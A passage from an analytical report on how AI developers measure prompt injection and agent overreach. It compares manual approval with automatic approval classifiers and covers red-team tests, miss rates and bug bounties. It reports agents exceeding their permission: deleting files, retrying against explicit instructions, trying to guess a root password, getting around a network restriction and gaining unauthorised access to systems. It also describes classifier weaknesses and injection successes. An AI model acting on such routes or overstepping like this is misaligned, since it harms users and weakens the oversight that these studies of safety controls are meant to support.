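That last possibility seriously limits the study. The testers had a task to finish and could not lose any of their own work by making a mistake, so someone working on a company's live database might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual, which would make the 13.6% too high. The study can't show which effect was larger.

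Each person saw only one swapped prompt, so the 13.6% could mean either that nearly everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none. This matters for choosing a default because, in the second case, some users would lose a nearly perfect check by switching to a classifier that misses 11%. Giving each tester several swapped prompts could have distinguished the two cases.

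The test may also have suited the classifier, because auto mode compares each action with what the user asked for, and a dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task should stand out. Real overreach is harder to spot because it usually looks like a step towards the goal. Auto mode had missed 17% of real cases in Anthropic's March test. Anthropic did not publish the commands from the tester study, so outsiders can't check how much they resembled real overreach.

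Anthropic was testing its own product against the alternative it wanted to replace. The vendor recorded the responses, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic reported the results. Willison pointed out that the classifier would still have let 11% of the commands through.

### People who refused more often

An independent experiment found much more resistance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and personal errands. The agent proposed 11 actions that were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven that went beyond them. Prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or money involved.

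People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study. Their decisions depended heavily on the action. Of 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. A clearly dangerous command should be refused, but a user who approves an unrequested call to the airport may be glad of the help. Overreach was also much more common in Yan's study, at seven actions in 18, so participants had more reason to expect it. The sessions were short, and the wording was easier to understand. Any of these differences could explain why people refused more often, but the result makes it hard to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human attention.

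In Yan's second group, a Claude model acted as an automatic reviewer. It allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, although they saw fewer prompts than the first group. If the model had blocked those ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three actions the user needed. This small test used seven scripted cases and doesn't measure how well automatic blocking works in a real product.

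The third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group with no rules. Yan could not determine why. Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well people are protected.

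### How many risky actions would a person stop?

In OpenAI's January 2025 test, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If people stopped only 13.6% of the risky actions they saw, the share stopped overall would be

*0.92 × 0.136 ≈ 12.5%.*

Replacing 13.6% with Yan's 59.6% would make the total about 55%, so most of the uncertainty is about people rather than the agent.

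Multiplying the two numbers gives only an illustration, because they come from different settings. OpenAI tested a browser agent on tasks such as purchases and emails, and the model itself decided when to ask. Anthropic's testers saw terminal commands from a coding agent and had probably seen many harmless prompts before the dangerous one. A person who overlooks a destructive command may still notice the wrong address on an email. The calculation also assumes that people are equally likely to catch every risky action the agent asks about. Nobody has published both numbers for the same product and the same users.

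### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a production system, such as deleted database rows.

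Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic checked. This evidence is more realistic than the tester study because the users had real work at stake, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the gap.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes had the same number of seriously harmful sessions. For example, if there were 63 such sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if longer unattended sessions gave the pipeline more harmless things to flag. The bias could also make auto mode look worse than it is. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions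 in either group or how often the pipeline flagged each mode.

Users may also choose manual approval when mistakes would do more harm. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode to work on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more chances to harm production systems, whether the human or the automatic reviewer is better. A fair comparison would assign similar tasks to the two modes at random.

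In "manual approval" sessions, a person may not have approved the harmful action. Many users allow broad classes of commands, so some actions in those sessions probably ran without a prompt. Including these actions is reasonable when comparing the products as people use them, but it would make the result less informative about people who read each request.

Anthropic gave three examples of actions that auto mode stopped in its employees' sessions. In one, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs on a computing cluster, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another, an employee asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. Both are clear cases of overreach with no attacker. The classifier stopped them, but nobody knows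 whether the employees would have refused them too.

Counts of blocked actions are harder to interpret. Gusto found a denial in about 10% of its sessions, which Anthropic called evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate from the March test, a session with 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial. Gusto's denials could therefore be mostly false alarms, and someone would have to check them to find out.

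### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for actions that auto mode would wrongly allow. It inserted synthetic attacks involving broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared its successful attacks with Anthropic, which gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public.

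Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic could study while making its changes. If the unseen set had also started at a 12% miss rate, halving those misses and adding 2% of the other 88% would bring it to about 7.8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic could study. Anthropic warned that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

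Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the work as a pilot for developing its methods and gives no miss rates. It lists unresolved questions for builders of such classifiers, including "What does it actually mean for a user to authorise an action?" One answer is for users to state the limits of their permission more clearly. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the approval classifiers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. It reports that the classifiers judge better when the scope of the user's permission is explicit.

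Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and tried each ten times, for 720 attempts. Red-teamers had optimised the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7.

| Agent | Permission mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
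| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence of auto mode's own contribution, because the models had resisted nearly every attack before the classifier became involved. An average success rate of 0.09% fits two successes in 2,160 attempts, if each of three Claude models faced all 720. OpenAI's Auto-review had many more successful attacks to stop in this test, and it cut them from 137 to 42, or by about 69%.

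Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same custom browser tools, without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension, so the results may not show how the companies' full products compare. Anthropic wrote that the results mainly measure the underlying models, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review. The result of zero also does not mean that auto mode is secure. Later in August, Willison (2026) reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that, by Rehberger's account, worked 80% of the time.

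### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode unless the user had set another default. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that the change took effect on 14 August. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through cloud providers still had to opt in at first. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and VS Code sessions in recent versions of Claude Code now start in auto mode on every plan.

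Anthropic described its published results as "the safety data and customer results motivating the change". As with the August release of Claude in Chrome, the results were a reason for requiring fewer human approvals, but this time they included a measurement of the approvals that the classifier replaced.

Anthropic sells the coding agent, so it had a commercial reason to offer auto mode as well as a safety one. Auto mode lets the agent work nine times longer between interruptions, according to Vorwerck, and Anthropic reported that business customers who used it completed about 25% more pull requests.

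Anthropic also claimed more than its evidence supports when it wrote that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure. The tester study and the flagged sessions compared auto mode with manual review, but the published results from Apollo and Trajectory Labs included no human reviewers, so they can't show that auto mode did better than a person.

On 22 October Anthropic added to its August post an announcement that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week. It also noted that the post's data were "specifically for Claude Code". Many people who use the other apps can't read a terminal command, which is a reason to expect little from their approval of one. But Yan's participants, who also had no software background, refused most of the overreach when the prompt plainly described what the agent was about to do.

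## Why injection tests are tied to controls more often

There seems to be no count of how often companies tie each kind of test to a control. The closest source is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers disclose. It recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, using information public at the end of 2025. Developers documented defences against prompt injection for seven of the 30. The Index has no category for overreach, so it gives no comparable figure.

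The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, so for most agents there were no such results to link to permission controls. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Any difference in how often injection and overreach tests are tied to controls therefore shows up mainly in the documents of a few large companies.

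The Index also excludes tests of the underlying model, which probably leaves out more work on overreach than on injection. Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 is an example. Anthropic tested injection in coding, on a computer screen and in the browser, each time with and without its product safeguards, so those three tests could show what a safeguard does. None of the overreach tests in the document could show this. Anthropic tested overreach on a computer screen by changing only the system prompt, and wrote that its alignment results did not cover the effects of "model-external safeguards".

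The safeguards did not always do well in those three tests. In the browser, they cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 31.5% to 0.5%. On a computer screen, they cut it only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and they made no statistically significant difference when an attacker had 200 attempts.

This document suggests that developers test for overreach but seldom with permission controls switched on. It is only one document from one company, though, and Anthropic did measure Claude Code's auto mode on real overreach. Six explanations for the gap seem plausible.

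| Explanation | What it predicts | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| An injected instruction plainly lacks the user's consent, while overreach turns on what the user meant | More grading errors and disputes over overreach | Documents for the errors, inference for their effect on controls |
| Testers can generate attacks in bulk but must catch real overreach in use | Much larger test sets for injection | Documents |
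| Security teams already had red teams, bug bounties and regression tests | Rewards and routine tests that cover injection and omit overreach | Documents |
| Developers answer overreach by retraining | Less overreach in newer models, with no new control | Documents for the retraining, inference that it replaces controls |
| An outside attacker is easier to discuss than a company's own model | More published about attacks than about misconduct | Inference |
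| One control serves both risks and gets credited to the one that is easier to measure | Controls that could stop overreach, presented as injection defences | Documents for the shared controls, inference about the credit |

### One inbox, two tests

Suppose a user tells a browser agent to "clear out my inbox". To test for injection, a tester plants an email with instructions to forward every invoice to an outside address, and a program checks whether the agent sent them there. Grading doesn't require working out what the user meant, because no reading of the request includes sending invoices to a stranger. Anthropic graded its browser test for Opus 4.8 this way.

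To test for overreach, the tester gives the agent the same inbox without the planted email. The agent might do any of the following, and the grade depends on how the tester interprets four words.

| What the agent does | If "clear out" means archive | If "clear out" means get rid of junk |
|---|---|---|
| Archives old newsletters | Authorised | Authorised |
| Moves old newsletters to the bin | Overreach | Authorised |
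| Permanently deletes everything over a year old | Overreach | Disputed |
| Unsubscribes from the newsletters | Overreach | Disputed |
| Deletes a folder outside the inbox | Overreach | Overreach |

A strict tester would count four of the five actions as overreach, and a lenient one might count only the last. If an agent did each of them equally often, the strict tester would report an overreach rate of 80% and the lenient one 20%.

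The tester could remove the ambiguity by changing the request to "archive everything older than a month and delete nothing", and a program could then grade the result. But the test would then measure whether the agent obeys an explicit limit, which someone who types only "clear out my inbox" has not set.

Injection tests are easy to grade partly because testers choose attacks that request actions nothing like those the task requires. In the Claude for Chrome pilot's best-known attack, a fake email told the agent to delete messages. If the user had asked the agent to clear out the inbox, a deletion would have been weak evidence that the attack worked, since the agent might have deleted the messages anyway. To measure the attack's effect, the tester would also have to run the task without the email. If the agent deleted the messages in 30% of those runs and in 50% of the runs with the email,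 the attack would account for about 20 percentage points.

### Does ambiguous consent explain the gap?

Developers find overreach hard to judge. People who tried Opus 4.8 before its release told Anthropic that it sometimes deleted files when this was "only debatably necessary for the task". They also complained that it kept stopping to ask unnecessary questions. A stricter control would help with the first complaint but make the second worse, so developers can't tell from these reports alone how strict to be. Hijacking doesn't create this conflict, since no user wants an agent to obey an attacker. Auto mode also had trouble judging overreach. When it erred, it usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

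Grading errors also distort results more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain overreach, and a grader catches all of it but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless runs. The measured rate would be about 3%, and two-thirds of the flagged runs would be false alarms. A program that checks whether an email reached a particular address makes far fewer such errors.

Still, much overreach is unambiguous. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases where Opus 4.8 retried failed requests against explicit instructions, reasoning that the overall goal mattered more. An early version of the model tried to guess a system's root password, which would have given it full control of the machine. Few users would disagree about how to grade that attempt. Impossible tasks are also clear to grade, because testers decide in advance that the agent should stop and report the problem.

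Ambiguity is also a reason to have a permission control. If nobody knows whether "clear out" includes permanent deletion, the agent can ask, and the user's answer settles it. Operator's confirmations worked this way. Unclear consent explains why overreach is hard to score and why approval classifiers miss some of it, but it is a poor explanation for a shortage of confirmations.

### The supply of test cases

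The sizes of test sets broadly fit this explanation. Anthropic tested auto mode on 1,000 synthetic data leaks but only 52 real overeager actions. A measured miss rate of 10% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points with 52 cases and about two with 1,000. A developer would need roughly 370 cases per version to have an 80% chance of confirming that a new classifier had cut the miss rate from 17% to 10%, assuming the two versions were tested on different cases.

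Collecting that many could take a long time. Anthropic found attempts by Opus 4.8 to get around a network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At that rate, 1,000 examples would require more than 10 million responses. Serious incidents are even rarer. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

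A large, repeatable test can justify removing a safeguard as well as adding one. Anthropic used to attach a reminder to the files Claude Code read, telling the model to consider whether they were malicious. It dropped the reminder after finding no measurable benefit for any model any longer. The test behind that decision covered harmful requests from users, not injections, but it shows how a developer can use a test that is easy to repeat. A 52-case test would support such a decision only if the effect was large.

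Developers can, however, generate overreach scenarios in bulk. Anthropic's automated audit runs each model through 2,600 simulated sessions based on about 1,300 scenario descriptions, and OpenAI tested Auto-review mainly on synthetic cases. Making the scenarios realistic is harder. Opus 4.8 easily told Anthropic's fully simulated sessions from real ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the model distinguished real usage from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. Opus 4.8 had more trouble with sessions that Anthropic had built from real work and continued in a coding sandbox. This method is promising but requires real sessions to start from.

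Asking a model what it would do in a given situation takes even less work. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes this as the predominant kind of test and argues that it is a poor guide to what agents do. For example, an agent might delete a folder without permission on step 40 of a long task, even though its model had answered that it would never do this.

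Attack tests probably suffer less from this shortage of cases, because the attacker's text can be the same in a test as on a real page. But successful attacks can also be scarce. In Anthropic's coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker at first found none that worked on the latest models, and the two companies had to train a stronger attacker. If every attack fails, even a thousand of them reveal little about which safeguard is better. The shortage of cases is still among the best-supported explanations, at least for the approval classifiers, because Anthropic gave it as the reason its own test set was so small.

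### Red teams and bug bounties

Prompt injection resembles problems that security teams already handle, so companies used their existing methods to deal with it. OpenAI's human red-teaming of ChatGPT agent covered biological risk and prompt injection, but not ordinary mistakes, and organisations that specialise in cybersecurity testing did the injection work. According to Parker, Google's automated attacks on Chrome's agent likewise serve as regression tests, because they show whether a change has made the agent easier to hijack.

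Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 people who build AI agents at IBM. Nine had adapted access controls to their agents and 11 filtered the data going in or out, both long-standing security practices. But the developers lacked reliable ways to tell whether their safeguards worked. Nine said they had little guidance on agent risks, and one described having "zero resources available".

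The same interviews show that developers can have controls without tying them to tests. Seven developers made users confirm or revise the agent's actions, eight restricted its tools, and one made sure its actions could be undone. These are sensible precautions against overreach, and a developer can take them without measuring how often the agent overreaches. The study covers one company and did not compare injection with overreach directly, so it is suggestive at best.

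Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws, give a more direct comparison. Staufer and colleagues found bounties or other channels for reporting vulnerabilities for 18 of the 30 agents they studied, compared with five that had internal safety results. The comparison depends on which flaws the bounties pay for.

Google offers up to $20,000 for serious flaws in Chrome's agent that breach its security boundaries. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a one-week contest in which red-teamers competed for prizes by hijacking Opus 4.8 and other models, without knowing which model they were attacking. Anthropic's older programme for model safety offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many requests (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

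Anthropic's public bounty policy of May 2026 covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic accepts reports of ways to bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, but it was already working on a broader fix and warned that it would probably close many such reports as duplicates. The policy excludes problems with what the model writes, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address.

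OpenAI (2026) launched a broader Safety Bug Bounty in March, with rewards of up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The program covers injection attacks that work at least half the time. It also covers any other "potentially harmful action" by one of OpenAI's agents if the report shows plausible and material harm.

| Programme | What it rewards | Reward | Would it cover overreach? |
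|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Chrome's agent | Breaches of security boundaries | Up to $20,000 | Only if the agent crossed such a boundary |
| Anthropic and Gray Swan contest | Successful injections in 12 scenarios | Share of a prize pool | No |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks | Up to $25,000 | No |
| Anthropic, public programme | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Includes $100 for reports that lead to a documentation change | Not the model's behaviour itself |
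| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Injections and other harmful agent actions | Up to $7,500 | Possibly |

OpenAI's category for other harmful actions does not mention an attacker, so a report of an agent that emptied an inbox without being asked might qualify. OpenAI's programme is the only one of these that clearly leaves room for overreach, though OpenAI did not give overreach as an example.

Overreach is harder to report to a company than an injection. A researcher can rerun an injection that works half the time and show it to the company within minutes. If an agent overreaches in one run out of 100, the researcher would need about 69 runs to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. Even if the company agreed that the behaviour was bad, it might have nothing specific to patch. OpenAI will consider flaws outside its listed categories if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps",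 a condition that a software bug is more likely to meet than an agent's tendency to overreach.

Bounties only partly explain why injection tests are tied to controls more often. Anthropic tested Claude in the one-week contest without its product safeguards, so the results measured the models and could not show whether any control worked. The link between injection and controls came from Anthropic's own tests. Security staff also sometimes catch overreach. One IBM developer told Lee and colleagues that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for "trying to find and delete root folder". Security teams seem to notice overreach when it looks like an attack, and an agent deleting too many emails while clearing out an inbox would not look like one.

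### Retraining instead of a visible control

If developers fix overreach by training, a newer model should overreach less while the product's permissions stay the same. Opus 4.8 fits this prediction. On the impossible computer-screen tasks, it overreached less than every earlier Claude model, whichever system prompt it had, and a prompt discouraging overreach lowered the rate further. Anthropic announced no permission control with that result.

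In one case, Anthropic found that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents had made the model more dishonest. It removed this training for Opus 4.8, which no longer misbehaved in a simulated shop but was easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A test had led to a change in training, but users would not have seen that change in the permission settings.

However, companies also retrain against injection, so if retraining made other controls unnecessary, it should have done so for both problems. OpenAI listed safety training among its defences against injection for ChatGPT agent but not among its defences against mistakes, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. It did train the agent to ask for confirmation, though, which blurs the distinction.

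Perhaps the difference is in how far each company trusts training to solve the problem completely. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited OpenAI's earlier admission that injection may never be fully solved. A company that believes this has a lasting reason to build defences outside the model. Opus 4.8 was also easier to hijack in coding than its predecessor, with 7.03% of attempts succeeding, compared with 2.34%. Safeguards cut these rates to 2.09% and 0.43% respectively, so Anthropic could release a more vulnerable model and cite the safeguards as compensation. Opus 4.8 had improved on overreach, so Anthropic had less need to make a similar argument there.

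That account is an inference. A direct test would be to see how a developer responds when a new model overreaches more than the one before it. Opus 4.6 did so on screen-based tasks, and Anthropic named no permission control in response. Developers may therefore prefer retraining, but the published record does not show that they considered a control and decided that training made it unnecessary.

### Is an attacker easier to talk about?

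A company might be more comfortable warning about criminals than admitting that its own product deletes things. Launch announcements are consistent with this. Anthropic cited defences against injection to justify the general release of Claude in Chrome, but published overreach results in system cards, which run to hundreds of pages and probably have far fewer readers than the announcements.

But Anthropic has been quite open about its models' misbehaviour. It disclosed Mythos 5's reckless actions near the front of a system card, and it published the four cases of unauthorised access, which it cited when it raised its rating of alignment risk. OpenAI also disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions in internal use. A company that wanted to hide its model's misbehaviour would have left these incidents out.

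Companies also limit what they disclose about attacks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, the researcher Aonan Guan showed that injections could make three coding tools leak passwords and access tokens. Anthropic paid Guan $100, Microsoft's GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None issued a public advisory, so users of older versions were not warned. Google has also published no attack rates for Chrome's agent, and OpenAI withheld details of the attacks on ChatGPT agent to avoid giving attackers a "roadmap".

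This explanation is therefore weak as a general account of what companies disclose. A narrower version, that attackers are easier to discuss in a product launch, may be right. Companies usually explain permission controls in launch posts because the controls are product features, and a post that mentions only attackers will tie the controls to attacks. Nobody outside the companies can say whether embarrassment is the reason.

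#### What safety frameworks require

Companies also publish some risk information because their own policies require it. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The analysis covers what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. Because the policy is concerned with catastrophic risk, it would cover an agent whose actions, even inadvertent ones, made a later global disaster substantially more likely. It would not require Anthropic to report how often an agent oversteps in less serious ways, such as by emptying a user's inbox.

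OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar in scope, committing the company to track capabilities that create new risks of severe harm. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI applied the framework to biological and chemical weapons and covered mistaken purchases and emails in a separate part of the system card. Half of the agents in the Index came from developers with a published safety framework, and ten came from developers without one.

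However, these frameworks cannot be the reason injection is better documented, because the risk categories that Anthropic and OpenAI assess under them do not single out injection either. Both companies published their injection rates although the frameworks did not require it. A legal requirement might have more influence than the frameworks. Eleven of the 35 IBM developers ranked risks partly by the consequences of breaking the law, and Lee and colleagues name European data-protection and AI rules as important motives. A law requiring companies to report everyday overreach would probably get more of them to measure it. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting has not been enough.

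### One control, two risks

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent has a table that matches each risk with its defences. Rearranged by defence, it looks like this.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Agent's mistakes | Harmful requests from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes | – | Yes |
| Automated monitors and filters | Yes | – | – |
| User confirmations | Yes | Yes | – |
| Watch mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
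| Limits on the terminal's network access | Yes | – | – |
| Memory switched off | Yes | – | – |

The table's column for mistakes includes cases in which the agent fails to ask for confirmation when it should, which is the closest OpenAI's categories come to overreach. The column lists two defences, and both also appear under injection. The table therefore lists no control that OpenAI built for mistakes alone, even though confirmations are what a user would want before an agent clears out an inbox.

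OpenAI reported the results of its confirmation tests in the section on mistakes. The section on injection mentions confirmations only briefly and refers the reader there. Operator's confirmations had also followed a test of ordinary mistakes. In the two best-documented OpenAI cases, then, the figures for this shared control come from tests without an attacker. If a shared control were credited to whichever risk is easier to measure, OpenAI should have reported them under injection.

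Google's account of Chrome supports the explanation better. Parker presents user confirmations as protection against both mistakes and attacks, but describes the critic only as a defence against hijacking and data theft, though it could also stop overreach. The approval classifier in Claude in Chrome is similar, because Anthropic published browser results only for attacks.

Shared controls may therefore make the gap look larger than it is. A company that adds a critic to guard against injection has also done something about overreach, even if it doesn't measure the benefit. But the benefit could be small, because a classifier might recognise a transfer of invoices to a stranger almost every time and still let an agent delete a year of email because the user said "clear out".

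Developers can compare how well a control handles injection and overreach by testing it on both. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic data leaks. In OpenAI's, Auto-review stopped about nine in ten cases of both overreach and injection, counting all categories of injection. Neither company has published both figures for a browser agent.
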